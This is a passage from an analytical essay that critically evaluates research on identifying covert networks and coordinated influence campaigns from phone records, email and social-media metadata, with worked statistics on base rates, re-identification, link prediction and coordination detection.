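Jonas and Harper's example of failure is a list that Hank Asher, who owned a data company, made just after the attacks of September 11, 2001, using criteria that included ethnicity and religion. It named 1,200 people as the biggest threats, and five of them were hijackers. More than 99% of the list was wrong, even though the hijackers' identities and methods were already known. Jonas and Harper would have started with Nawaf Alhazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two future hijackers whom the CIA had already connected to al-Qaeda.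 The two lived together in San Diego, where Alhazmi was in the phone book, and other hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and a frequent-flyer account.

Machine learning has improved greatly since 2006, but there are still too few known members to train on. Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci point out in *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (2020) that adding people from watch lists would train the software on the lists' mistakes. Software given many features and few cases also finds meaningless correlations, such as one between terrorism and shoe size.

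A better detector could in principle overcome the low base rate, but to reach 50% precision in the search of 100 million people, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, a tester would have to run the detector on about 300,000 known non-members, even if it flagged none of them.

### Flags as a queue for review

Kim Taipale replied directly to Jonas and Harper in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), which he presented to the US Senate. He accepted their arithmetic. In his own example, a 99.9% accurate classifier used to search 300 million people for 3,000 terrorists flags about 100 innocent people for every terrorist. But he argued that a flag should lead only to further screening and never count as proof of guilt.

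He also proposed training separate models on more common activities that may precede an attack, such as identity theft, money transfers and running front businesses, and combining their results. That would give the software more examples to learn from, though most people who steal identities are not planning an attack.

Taipale would judge a method by its "lift", which is how much more common true cases are among the flagged people than in the general population. Asher's list looks impressive by that standard. One in 240 people on it was a hijacker, compared with about one in 16 million in the country, although hindsight makes the comparison unfair. The detector in the bulk example has a lift of about 980. To rebut Jonas, Taipale also quoted Jonas's own statement from earlier in 2006 that data mining could be "quite useful" for deciding which of hundreds of thousands of expired visas to look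 at first.

The value of a queue depends on how long it takes to review. If a reviewer needs ten hours per file, the 100,989 files from the bulk search would take about 600 people a year, or roughly 1,000 hours for each member found. The 45 files from the two-hop search would take about 23 hours for each member found.

To limit the cost, Taipale proposes screening in stages, with a cheap test first and a more expensive one only for those who remain. This can work very well. If a second check keeps 95% of the flagged members and wrongly keeps 1% of the others, it leaves about 940 members and 1,000 innocent people, a precision of 48%. But these figures assume that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If it relies on the same phone calls, it may make many of the same mistakes. If it wrongly keeps half of the innocent people, precision stays below 2%.

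To run a check that makes different mistakes, the agency needs different evidence, such as bank records or messages, on about 100,000 people who have done nothing wrong. Harper (2007) told the same Senate committee that predictive data mining would expose law-abiding Americans to investigation for "entirely lawful and innocent behavior". Taipale conceded that each stage adds privacy and screening burdens, and that only further research on real systems could show whether those burdens were acceptable. Software that reads the files could save reviewers most of their time, but it would still have to open innocent people's records.

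Taipale is right that low precision alone does not make a list useless. His argument is convincing for visas, where the government already holds the files and a check takes little effort. It is much weaker for a search of a whole population's phone records, unless the agency has an independent second test that it can justify running on 100,000 people. The burden of review also restrains only agencies that care about mistakes. A government that wants to frighten a protest movement may be content to question 100 people for every organiser it finds.

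### Influence or similarity

Identifying who influences whom in a network is harder than identifying its members, and even perfect records of contact and behaviour may not be enough. The main obstacle is homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate.

Suppose Ana and Ben phone each other regularly. Ben goes to a banned protest, and Ana goes to the next one. Perhaps Ben persuaded her. Or perhaps they became friends because they share a grievance, and each would have gone anyway.

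In a hypothetical world without influence, there are 100 pairs of friends like Ana and Ben. In 50 pairs, both friends are committed to the cause, and each has an 80% chance of attending. In the other 50, neither is committed, and each has a 20% chance. Ben attends in 50 of the 100 pairs, and Ana also attends in 34 of those, or 68%. When Ben stays home, Ana attends in 16 of 50, or 32%. In a second hypothetical world, nobody has a prior commitment and Ana tends to follow Ben, with a 68% chance of attending if he did and 32% if he didn't. The attendance records would look the same in both worlds.

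| Ana's chance of attending | Ben attended | Ben chose to stay home | Police kept Ben home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 68% | 32% | 50% |
| Influence only | 68% | 32% | 32% |

The last column assumes that the police choose at random which Bens to detain. Random detention distinguishes the two explanations because it changes Ben's behaviour regardless of his views. If similarity explains the pattern, Ana's chance of attending stays at its average of 50% when Ben is detained.

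*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) proves that when an unrecorded trait affects both people's ties and their behaviour, influence cannot in general be distinguished from the tendency of similar people to form ties. Ben's past behaviour is a clue to his traits. If he and Ana are friends, his traits are a clue to hers, which affect what she does next. His behaviour therefore predicts hers even if he has no effect on her. Adding both people's earlier behaviour to the analysis does not, in general, remove the problem.

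Researchers had hoped that one-sided friendships would help distinguish influence from similarity. If Ana names Ben as a friend but he does not name her, influence should run mainly from Ben to Ana, whereas similarity might seem to work equally in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas tested this idea on simulated networks of 400 people with no influence at all. The analysis found a stronger effect in the direction that influence would predict in about 77% of 5,000 runs, compared with the roughly 50% expected without bias.

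Shared circumstances can create the same illusion. In an example from Shalizi and Thomas, two friends jump off a bridge because it is collapsing.

One solution is to measure every trait that affects both ties and behaviour, or at least enough traits to account fully for either the ties or the behaviour. This is rarely realistic. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a study of an online service that matched users on 46 characteristics and could still have missed something important. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that such data are expensive and that existing network datasets are very unlikely to contain enough of them. Call detail records contain almost no data on these traits.

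Another way to separate influence from similarity is to find a comparison person who is as similar to Ana as Ben is but cannot influence her. If Ben's behaviour predicts hers better than this person's does, the difference is presumably influence. Researchers can also make strong assumptions about how people form ties and respond to each other, but their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Shalizi and Thomas found that assuming straight-line relationships was not enough to separate the two.

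The cleanest solution is an experiment in which researchers randomly choose who receives a message and see whether those people's friends change their behaviour. An accidental phone outage might serve the same purpose if it cut off some of Ana's contacts regardless of their views. A government-imposed outage in restless districts would not, because people there already differed from everyone else.

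## Tests on phone records, email and reconstructed covert groups

Contact and identity are easier to test than influence because researchers can often find out the right answer. Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler kept gathering volunteers' phone records after their early MetaPhone results, and in 2016 they and John Mitchell published the full study as *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata*. Their Android app copied the call and text logs of 823 adults over eight months, according to PBS's *Your phone metadata is more revealing than you think*. Each entry gave the numbers, time, direction and length. Stanford News reports a total of more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts.

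### From numbers to names, partners and habits

Call detail records leave out customers' names. To test how much protection that gives, Mayer and Mutchler looked up 5,000 of the numbers in three free sources, Yelp, Google Places and Facebook, and matched 27.1% of them. They then took a random sample of 100 numbers and identified the person or business behind 60 with less than an hour of Google searches, or 73 when they added the three free sources. Intelius, a cheap commercial service, matched 74 of the 100 on its own. In the published study, automated and manual searches together identified 82% of numbers, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata*. Some of these were businesses, which want the public to find them, so the rate for private mobiles was probably lower.

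The team also tried to identify each volunteer's romantic partner, using Facebook data for the correct answers. Mayer and Mutchler reported in 2013 that, among volunteers who had a partner, the partner was the most-called number for over 60% and the most-texted number for over 70%. Telling whether someone had a partner at all was much harder. The two problems can't really be separated in practice, because a rule that picks the most-texted number will also label someone, perhaps a sister or a flatmate, as a single person's partner.

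An older experiment did better with richer data. For *Inferring Friendship Network Structure by Using Mobile Phone Data* (2009), Nathan Eagle, Alex Pentland and David Lazer gave 94 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology phones that logged calls and detected each other over Bluetooth, then asked them who their friends were. The phone data alone was enough to infer 95% of the friendships. Friends spent time near each other off campus in the evenings and at weekends, while colleagues who were not friends met at work. Much of this evidence came from physical proximity, which an ordinary call log does not record.

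Mayer and Mutchler inferred sensitive traits from calls to organisations with a narrow purpose. A long call to a religious institution suggests the caller's faith, and a call to a political campaign suggests support for the candidate. In a preliminary analysis, they used public directories to identify 18% of the 33,688 numbers that 546 volunteers had contacted. They then looked for revealing combinations of calls. One volunteer had called a cardiologist, a local drugstore and the hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats, and probably had a heart condition. Another often called both a gun dealer that advertised AR semiautomatic rifles and the support line of a company that makes them.

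The researchers corroborated both guesses from public sources. They chose not to contact three other volunteers whose records suggested equally private matters, so those guesses went unchecked. The examples show that call logs can expose a secret, but they give no error rate, because the team selected a few striking cases and did not check a guess for every volunteer. A guess could be wrong if, for example, someone called a cardiologist to arrange an appointment for a parent.

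The estimate that about 25,000 people are within two hops of one phone comes from the same volunteers' data. It assumes 18 months of records and excludes national hub numbers, according to Chicago Policy Review. A presidential review group had assumed 100 contacts per phone, which gives 10,000 people, PBS reported. The higher figure is based on real logs, but it is an extrapolation because the app had no logs from the volunteers' contacts. In a related analysis of three hops, Mayer and Mutchler substituted randomly chosen volunteers for the unknown contacts in 10,000 simulated searches. The volunteers had all chosen to install an app about government surveillance, so their calling habits may not have been typical.

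These records are now more than a decade old. Most messages now go through apps, so a phone company's log probably reveals less about someone's life than it did then. Methods for analyzing such records, however, have improved. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing (2016), the researchers called their dataset "small and unrepresentative" and their machine learning "relatively rudimentary".

### Recognising people by their habits

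Re-identification means matching a record stripped of its name to a known person. Creţu, Monti and colleagues tested it in *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time* (2022), using 35 weeks of records from 43,606 customers of a mobile operator. The first 15 weeks were the nameless dataset. An imagined attacker had one later week of records for a known target and had to find the same person in the nameless set. Everyone's pseudonym changed between the two periods, so the attacker could not simply look for the same contacts in both.

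The software first turned each person's week into features, such as the number of contacts and the typical time between calls. A graph neural network, like the one described earlier but with a learned weight for each neighbour, combined the features of a person and their contacts into a single list of numbers, a profile. To train it, the researchers used sets of three profiles, two from the same person in different weeks and one from somebody else. For each set, the software calculated an error:

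error = max( 0, distance(same person) − distance(different person) + margin )

With a margin of 0.5, if the two profiles of the same person are 0.2 apart and the stranger's is 0.9 away, the sum is 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.2, so the error is zero and the software changes nothing. If the distances are 0.6 and 0.7, the error is 0.4, and the software adjusts its weights to bring the same person's profiles closer together and move the stranger's farther away. After training, its guess is the person in the nameless dataset whose profile is nearest the target's.

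| Records available on the target | Right person ranked first | In the top 10 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own calls and texts | 14.7% | 34.7% | 61.9% |
| Contacts' calls and texts as well | 52.4% | 77.2% | 92.4% |
| A third hop as well | 56.7% | 81.7% | 94.6% |

A random guess would be right once in 43,606 tries. The contacts' records helped a lot, even though the simplified two-hop map for a week held only about 17 people on average. The third hop added little, though a better design might make more use of it.

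These results were for a gap of one week between the two sets of records. With a gap of 20 weeks, the software still ranked the right person first 24.3% of the time with the contacts' records, and 5.8% of the time without them. When the attacker had 16 weeks of records on the target instead of one, the rate rose from 52.4% to 66.0%. Accuracy fell in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests that the software had learned people's weekly routines.

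Creţu and colleagues also reran a 2014 attack on the same data, and its AUC was misleading. The old method had an AUC of 0.868 for telling whether two profiles belonged to the same person, but it ranked the right person first only 0.3% of the time. The new method had an AUC of 0.998, but at a threshold that caught 99% of true matches, it also accepted 5% of false ones. In a dataset of this size, that is about 2,180 strangers for each target. Ranking is far more useful than a threshold in this case because the attacker knows that there is exactly one right answer.

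The researchers only searched for people who were in the dataset, but a police force may not know whether a suspect is in its data. A search for the nearest profile always returns somebody, so if the suspect used another operator, the software would return a stranger. It would need a limit on how distant a match can be, and the paper's identification rates do not show how well such a limit would work.

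Changing phones may not be enough to hide a member of a covert network. Someone who replaces a handset every month but keeps calling the same sort of people at the same sort of hours still has a recognisable pattern. However, nobody in the dataset was trying to avoid recognition, and a person who changed their habits along with their phone might be much harder to identify than these figures suggest. The finding also matters for data that companies sell or share, because European and Californian law lets them pass on anonymised records without users' consent. Some organisations assume that pseudonyms are enough to anonymise records, according to Science News' *How AI can identify people even in anonymized datasets*.

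Browsing records are similarly distinctive. Oliveira, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Browsing behavior exposes identities on the Web*, studied about nine million website visits by 2,148 people in Germany. For 95% of these people, the list of their four most visited web domains was unique within the group. Even when the researchers counted only visits to the 100 most popular domains, the list of a person's five most visited was unique for 82%.

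A unique list is only useful for tracking someone if it stays the same, which is why Oliveira and colleagues distinguish identifiable people from re-identifiable ones. They took ten hours of each person's browsing, split it in half and compared the lists. Lists of five domains re-identified 60% of people and lists of ten re-identified 80%. The two halves were adjacent, so the study does not show whether the lists would still match months later. The sample of 2,148 people was also far smaller than a country's population. Uniqueness fell slightly as the researchers added people, but adding one more domain to each list made up for it.

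### Hiding ties in known covert groups

The tests so far used ordinary people, but Boudourides (2026) used six groups that investigators had already uncovered. Four were cells behind bombings in Indonesia by the Islamist network Jemaah Islamiyah, one was the al-Qaeda cell in Hamburg, and one was a London gang. He hid 30% of the ties and groups at random, used the rest to score the candidates, and averaged the results over ten trials. The table gives the AUC of the Adamic-Adar score, which rates a pair by their shared contacts. A triangle is three people who all have ties to one another.

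| Network | People | Ties | Triangles | Adamic-Adar AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bali bombing, 2005 | 9 | 15 | 11 | 0.900 |
| Hamburg cell, 2001 | 12 | 23 | 23 | 0.892 |
| Bali bombing, 2002 | 15 | 24 | 22 | 0.878 |
| Australian Embassy bombing, 2004 | 10 | 15 | 8 | 0.783 |
| London gang, 2005–2009 | 50 | 85 | 46 | 0.693 |
| Christmas Eve bombings, 2000 | 14 | 16 | 5 | 0.578 |
| Enron email, 100 busiest accounts | 100 | 1,487 | 9,050 | 0.824 |

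Among the covert groups, the scores roughly follow the number of triangles per tie. Nearly everyone in the Hamburg cell's map belongs to at least one triangle, so when one side is hidden, the two people it joined still share a contact, which is evidence of the tie. The Christmas Eve map has only five triangles for 16 ties. Two people with a hidden tie there usually share no contact, so Adamic-Adar does little better than guessing. A cell structure that keeps people apart would look more like the Christmas Eve map, so its hidden ties would be harder to infer.

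The groups are so small that luck has a large effect. If a trial hides five ties and compares them with five false pairs, there are only 25 comparisons, and reversing one changes the AUC by 0.04. Boudourides also tested an exponential random graph model, which estimates the probability of a tie from general tendencies in the network, such as for triangles to close. Its AUC averaged 0.841 for the 2005 Bali group, but the standard deviation across the ten trials was 0.225. A difference of 0.1 between two methods on nine people is therefore very weak evidence that one is better.

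In a larger group, a moderate AUC also leaves many false leads to check. The London gang's 50 members form 1,225 pairs, of which 1,140 have no tie. With an AUC of 0.693, a hidden tie ranks below about 350 of these on average. For the nine Bali bombers, who have only 21 pairs without a tie, the average is about two.

Adamic-Adar was better at finding single ties than whole groups. When Boudourides averaged its scores over every pair in a candidate group, the averages had an AUC of 0.682 for the 2005 Bali bombers. CHESHIRE, the neural network built for scoring groups, reached 0.818 and beat the averaged scores on all six covert groups.

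CHESHIRE's most impressive result was an AUC of 0.912 on the 100 busiest accounts in Jeffrey Epstein's published emails, but that figure is hard to interpret. The paper lists 543 ties, 161 triangles and a density of 0.0060 for both this core and the full network of 426 accounts. Density is the share of possible pairs that have a tie, so 543 ties give 0.0060 for 426 accounts but would give 0.11 for 100. Both networks could have 543 ties only if the other 326 accounts had none. Most likely, someone copied the full network's figures into the core's row. The AUCs for the two differ slightly, so the test may have used the right data, but readers can't tell from the table how large the core was.

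A bigger limitation than size is that the six covert maps include only people whom investigators connected to the group, so the software never had to distinguish a bomber from an uninvolved contact, such as the bomber's landlord. The ties are also associations drawn from investigators' records, and in the London case they are joint offences, so the test is weak evidence of how the software would perform on call logs. Investigators may also have missed some real ties, and if the software proposed one of those, the test would count it as a mistake.

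### Why real gaps are not random

Hiding ties at random makes the software's task easier than it would be with a real covert group. Suppose a courier has four ties in a network and a program hides each tie with a probability of 30%. The program hides all four less than 1% of the time (0.3⁴ = 0.0081) and usually leaves two or three for the software to work from. If a real courier never uses a phone, none of the four ties appear in the phone records.

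Januar and colleagues describe several reasons why gaps in covert networks cluster like this. Someone who hides one relationship is likely to hide others. A secretive subgroup may meet only in private, so an investigator who misses one member misses the whole subgroup. Police also have limited time and spend it on the people they already consider important, which Januar and colleagues call a spotlight effect. They cite an earlier study that assumed ties were harder to see the further they were from Noordin Top, a leader of the Indonesian bombers. The spotlight effect can make an investigator's first guess look correct, because the person watched most closely will have the most recorded contacts.

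More information disappears between the wiretap and the court file. Police choose whose phone to tap and which calls to write up, prosecutors choose the calls that support the charges, and a judgment may mention only those that mattered to the verdict. A network that a researcher builds from a judgment therefore partly reflects what the prosecution needed to prove. Giulia Berlusconi's *Do All the Pieces Matter?* (2013) examines how the choice of court record affects the centrality scores that researchers use to identify key players.

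To test the effect of missing data, Januar and colleagues took the same six groups that Boudourides later used and treated the maps as complete. They then marked 10%, 35% or 60% of the pairs as unknown, following four patterns, some random and some not. This produced 7,200 incomplete networks, from which they tried to estimate the features of the originals.

Estimates of clustering, the tendency of a person's contacts to know each other, worsened most. In a closer analysis of the 2005 Bali group, the estimates were centred on the true value when the gaps were random. They fell well below it when real ties were more likely to go missing than pairs without a tie, and rose above it in the opposite case. Adamic-Adar depends on clustering, so these errors probably carry over to link prediction. The researchers also tested the common shortcut of treating every unknown pair as having no tie, which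 made the estimates look more certain than they were.

Boudourides did run one test of this kind, in which busy people's ties were more likely to be missing. The exponential random graph model performed about as well on the covert groups as it had with random gaps, though its score on the Epstein core fell from 0.574 to 0.520. This is mildly encouraging for cases where the police have missed some of a leader's contacts, but the test does not cover people who never appear in the records. Both papers assume that the analyst has a complete list of members, and Januar and colleagues call the problem of missing people "intractable".

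### Enron and the problem of hindsight

Enron seems to be a better test of whether metadata can reveal a secret purpose. The American energy company collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, and federal regulators later published the emails of about 150 employees. Researchers have the text, times and addresses of these messages, as well as the results of criminal trials.

Most tests on these emails do not involve the fraud. The AUC of 0.824 in the table measures only how well software identifies which employees wrote to each other. Tsugawa and Ohsaki (2025), in *Exploring Unknown Social Networks for Discovering Hidden Nodes*, used a larger Enron network of 33,696 accounts but invented the hidden members. In one test, they copied the network, labelled the copy malicious and joined the two with 80,000 random ties. In another, they defined the hidden accounts as the 10% nearest the edge of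 the network.

Their software explored these and other networks one account at a time. To find 90% of the hidden accounts, it needed at most 1.4 times as many queries as it would have with a full map of the network. But half the accounts in the first Enron test were malicious, and about 82% of a malicious account's ties led to other malicious accounts. Each query also revealed with certainty whether an account was malicious. An investigator would have to search a house or question someone to learn that, and might still fail.

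Other researchers did look for suspicious behaviour. Carey Priebe and colleagues' *Scan Statistics on Enron Graphs* (2005) used only the pattern of who emailed whom to look for weeks when activity around one person suddenly jumped. Such a jump may come from a conspiracy or a reorganisation. Dominic Lee and Priebe's *Bayesian Vertex Nomination* (2012) came closer to the question by starting from a few known fraudsters and trying to name another. However, it also used labels for which emails seemed fraudulent, so it did not test metadata alone.

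Researchers who test a program on whether it finds known fraudsters have a hindsight problem, because they know from the trials whom to look for and which months to examine. Convicted employees also tended to be senior, and senior people have distinctive email patterns whether or not they break the law. Suppose that 10 of 150 employees committed fraud and 8 of them were among the 30 most senior. A program that flagged those 30 because they emailed like executives would have a recall of 80% and a precision of 27%, four times the base rate, even though it was detecting seniority rather than fraud.

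The labels are unreliable too. Prosecutors did not charge everyone who knew about the fraud, and some people cooperated in exchange for leniency. In 2006 a judge vacated the conviction of Kenneth Lay, Enron's founder, because he had died before he could appeal. A researcher who labeled people by standing convictions would have to label him innocent.

A fair test would compare fraudsters with honest colleagues in the same jobs, and the researchers would commit to their list of suspects before anyone knew the verdicts. Even then, the evidence would come from one company, whose employees mostly wrote their emails without expecting strangers to study them. People who expect surveillance can call or talk in person instead of emailing.

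## Tests on covert influence campaigns on social media

Social media research has an advantage over the Enron studies because a company with inside data has listed accounts it believes took part in covert campaigns. In October 2018, Twitter began publishing the posts and account details of users it had linked to governments. According to *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), Twitter eventually shared more than 141 datasets from 21 countries, including every tweet since each account opened.

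Researchers also need ordinary accounts for comparison. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) supplies them for 26 campaigns that the platform attributed to 16 state actors. These accounts posted about the same topics as the campaigns, in the same period.

The labels have flaws. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) point out in *TeleTwin* that takedown lists are incomplete and lean towards what platforms already know how to detect. If a campaign hijacked someone's account, the archive also includes the real owner's earlier posts. Telegram, a major channel for wartime propaganda, publishes no takedown data.

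### Accounts that behave too much alike

Coordination detection means finding accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent. The links in the resulting network maps usually represent similarity, so two accounts can be strongly linked without ever having mentioned each other.

Researchers start by recording what each account shared and when. They turn each account's record into a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for every post, link or hashtag in the data. A common weighting, called TF-IDF, gives less weight to popular items:

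entry for item k = times the account shared k × log( N / n(k) )

N is the number of accounts, and n(k) is the number that shared item k. The software then compares two accounts, u and v, by cosine similarity:

similarity(u,v) = (u · v) / ( |u| × |v| )

The dot product u · v multiplies the two accounts' entries for each item and adds up the results. The length of u's vector, |u|, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two accounts that share the same things in the same proportions score 1, and two with nothing in common score 0.

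Suppose that 500 of 1,000 accounts reshared post P, while ten reshared post X and ten reshared post Y. With natural logarithms, P has a weight of 0.69, and X and Y each have a weight of 4.61.

| | Post P | Post X | Post Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account 1 | 0.69 | 4.61 | 0 |
| Account 2 | 0 | 4.61 | 0 |
| Account 3 | 0.69 | 0 | 4.61 |

Accounts 1 and 2 both reshared the obscure post X and have a similarity of 0.99. Accounts 1 and 3 have only the popular post in common, and their similarity is 0.02. Without the weights, the similarities would be 0.71 and 0.50.

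The software discards pairs of accounts whose similarity is unremarkable and runs community detection on the rest. Each resulting cluster is a possible campaign. Researchers can repeat the process for different kinds of behaviour. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) used five: resharing the same tweets, linking to the same websites, using the same hashtags, writing similar text, and resharing the same source's tweets within ten seconds of publication.

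How well a method detects a campaign depends heavily on which behaviour it tracks. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on the 26 labelled campaigns. Methods that counted shared retweets failed to detect the Iranian campaigns, and methods that used links sometimes scored close to zero. An investigator facing a new campaign does not know which behaviour will reveal it.

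Iannucci and colleagues therefore kept each behaviour in a separate layer and looked for clusters across all the layers. Within a layer, the weight of a tie depends on how close together two accounts acted and how many others did the same thing:

weight(u,v) = sum over shared actions of [ e^(−β × time gap) / (n − 1) ]

Here n is the number of accounts that took the action, and β sets how quickly a delay weakens the evidence. If β is 1 per hour and five accounts used a hashtag, a pair that used it six minutes apart gets a weight of 0.23, and a pair that used it five hours apart gets 0.002. If 1,001 accounts used the hashtag, the pair six minutes apart gets only 0.0009.

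The four-layer version ranked best on a measure that rewards large clusters made up mostly of campaign accounts. But its best single cluster tended to have high precision and low recall, so an investigator would reliably identify part of a campaign but still have to find the rest.

### Who posts after whom

Cosine similarity has no direction, so it cannot distinguish a leader from a follower. Erhardt and Pentland (2023), in *Hidden messages*, tried to add direction with the influence model. It treats each account as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present. An account has two states, posting and silent, and its next state can depend on the other accounts' current states as well as its own:

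P(i posts in the next hour) = sum over accounts j of [ d(i,j) × a(j,i) ]

d(i,j) is the probability that account i takes its cue from account j, which can be i itself. These probabilities add up to 1 for each i. a(j,i) is the probability that i then posts, and it has one value if j has just posted and another if j was silent.

In an invented example, a follower account responds to a leader's last state 80% of the time and to its own last state 20% of the time. When it responds to the leader, it posts with a probability of 0.9 if the leader posted in the previous hour and 0.05 if not. When it responds to its own state after a silent hour, it posts with a probability of 0.1. After an hour in which only the leader posted, the follower's probability of posting is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74. After an hour in which neither posted, it is (0.8 × 0.05) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.06. The leader responds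 only to its own last state, so the follower does not influence it.

An analyst starts with a record of the hours in which each account posted and estimates the probabilities that best fit it. Erhardt and Pentland did this for 31,521 tweets by 206 accounts. Half of the accounts belonged to a campaign that Twitter attributed to China and that promoted the government's version of its treatment of the Uyghurs. The other half were unaffiliated but had tweeted about the same subject. The researchers compared accounts hour by hour for each hashtag, link and mention.

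Coordination was more than seven times as strong among the state-linked accounts as among the unaffiliated ones. The most coordinated account had no followers and followed nobody, so it would not have appeared on a map of followers. It was often among the first to share a new link that other state-linked accounts then shared.

A real search would be much harder than this test, in which half the accounts were state-linked. The combined coordination network contained 75 of the 103 state-linked accounts and six of the 103 others, a precision of 93%. The researchers had drawn those 103 others at random from 27,003 unaffiliated accounts. If the network had included the same share of all 27,003, it would have contained about 1,570 of them, and its precision would have been about 5%.

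The model also measures less than its name suggests. If an operator schedules one account for noon and another for one o'clock, the first account's posts will predict the second's, though neither affects the other. This is the same problem of hidden common causes that Shalizi and Thomas described for friends. An account without followers probably did not persuade anyone through their feeds, so a common operator explains its high score better than influence does.

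News can have a similar effect. On January 19, 2021, the US secretary of state accused China of genocide, and the average hashtag coordination score was more than four times as high afterwards as before. The campaign's managers may have ordered a response, but people reacting separately to the same statement would also raise the score.

### Gaps between actions

Accounts on different platforms may have no visible ties, and encryption may hide what they write. In *Echoes of the hidden*, Somin, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used only the times when accounts acted. They calculated the gaps between consecutive actions, on the theory that members of a group prompt each other and so develop similar rhythms of bursts and pauses.

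For each account, Q(t) is the share of its gaps that last no longer than t. The difference between two accounts, called the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, is the largest vertical distance between their curves:

KS(u,v) = the maximum over t of | Q_u(t) − Q_v(t) |

Suppose one account's gaps are 1, 2, 2 and 60 minutes, a second's are 1, 2, 3 and 55, and a third's are 20, 25, 30 and 35. The first two accounts are 0.25 apart, because three-quarters of the first account's gaps last no more than two minutes, but only half of the second's do. The first and third are 0.75 apart. Accounts can count as similar without acting at the same moment. The software turns these distances into a network and looks for clusters.

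One test used 57 profiles on Twitter, Telegram and Instagram, and another used 61 traders in 49 cryptocurrency markets. In both, the method recovered the known groups better than approaches that used network structure, and better than several general-purpose AI models for analysing time series.

They also simulated networks to find out when timing identifies groups better than ties do. Timing did better when fewer than 70% of ties fell inside the groups. With half the ties inside, it scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true groups, and the best structural method scored 0.43. With all the ties inside, timing scored 0.72 and the best structural methods scored 1. However, the simulation favoured the timing method because the simulated members prompted one another to act, as that method assumes.

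None of the real groups was covert. The researchers grouped social media profiles by organisation, using names, biographies or other public information, and grouped traders by public tags that named the organisation or service provider behind each account. One employee may have run an organisation's accounts on two platforms, in which case the software detected that person's habits rather than coordination between people. Any claim that the method would also find members who hide their affiliation is an inference from these results.

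Somin and colleagues argue that hiding would be self-defeating because a group that delays its responses loses much of the benefit of acting together. That is plausible for market manipulation that has to happen within minutes, but a propaganda campaign can often wait a few hours. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that coordinated accounts already adjust their posting intervals and imitate the language of genuine communities.

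A related study, *Temporal fingerprints for identity matching across fully encrypted domains* (Somin, Erhardt and colleagues, 2025), used the same gaps to match accounts that belong to one person. It reports an AUC of 0.78 across 500 cryptocurrency markets with more than 250,000 daily traders. The method still correctly identified 35% of profiles after 52 weeks. About 3 in 1,000 random pairs of profiles belonged to the same trader, compared with 96% of the 100 highest-ranked pairs. An investigator could therefore rely on the highest-ranked pairs far more than one would expect from the AUC.

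The researchers took traders who used one cryptocurrency wallet in several markets and treated their activity in each market as a separate profile, so they knew which profiles belonged to the same trader. Unlike someone secretly running a second identity, these traders had no reason to behave differently from one market to the next.

### Did governments run campaigns together?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) claimed in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* that governments had coordinated their propaganda with each other. They used Twitter's archive to map the retweets, replies, mentions and quotes that passed between accounts linked to different governments from 2011 to 2021, and reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among 13 states.

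They had two further reasons for thinking this was strategic. In ten of the 13 states, contact with other states' accounts rose and fell at substantially different times from contact within the state's own campaign, so the cross-state contact looked like a separate operation. In seven of the 11 states with enough data, cross-state interactions drew more likes on average than internal ones, and the difference was statistically significant in five.

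The contacts were real but rare. Accounts linked to Russia initiated 356 of them in about 4.5 million tweets, and those linked to Uganda initiated five. The evidence of intent was even weaker, because Wang and colleagues assumed that every interaction between two states' accounts was coordinated. A Cuban propagandist who retweets a Venezuelan propagandist's criticism of American sanctions may be following a joint plan, or may simply have liked the post.

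Pantè and colleagues tested the claim against such users. For retweets and replies, they gave each account a suspiciousness score for its contact with another state's accounts:

suspiciousness = (S / T) × (S / P)

S is the number of the account's retweets or replies that went to the other state's accounts. T is its total number of retweets or replies, and P is the number of original posts by the other state's accounts. If an account makes only 20 retweets, and ten are of a foreign campaign that published 100 posts, it scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An account that makes 1,000 retweets, including the same ten, scores 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.

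The researchers then used a Mann-Whitney test, which is closely related to the AUC, to check whether state-linked accounts tended to score higher than control users. They made the same comparison for the five kinds of similar behaviour, using pairs of accounts from different states. The test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05.

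None of the 197 tests found a significant result for any pair of states. The lowest p-value listed is 0.39, for Armenian and Russian accounts that retweeted the same posts. The pairing of Qatar-linked accounts with accounts linked to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had looked suspicious on a map of total contacts, but its p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies.

A result this negative is slightly odd, because even if state-linked accounts and control users had behaved identically, about ten of the 197 tests should have produced p-values below 0.05 by chance. Perhaps ordinary users had stronger ties across countries than the propagandists did. The controls may also have been a poor match, since the people who compiled the data chose them by hashtag, which Pantè and colleagues acknowledge can capture conversations that are too broad or too narrow. Their test would also probably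 miss a small conspiracy, because a dozen accounts working with a foreign partner would barely affect a comparison of thousands of accounts.

The new data covered only seven of the original 13 states. These included both pairs the earlier study had examined closely (Cuba with Venezuela, and Russia with Iran) but not Saudi Arabia, whose accounts had initiated the most contacts with other states' accounts.

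Governments may still have cooperated, but the original study is not good evidence that they did. It showed that there was contact but assumed a common purpose, and the contact no longer looked unusual when other researchers added ordinary users to the analysis.

### Activists, fans and sponsors

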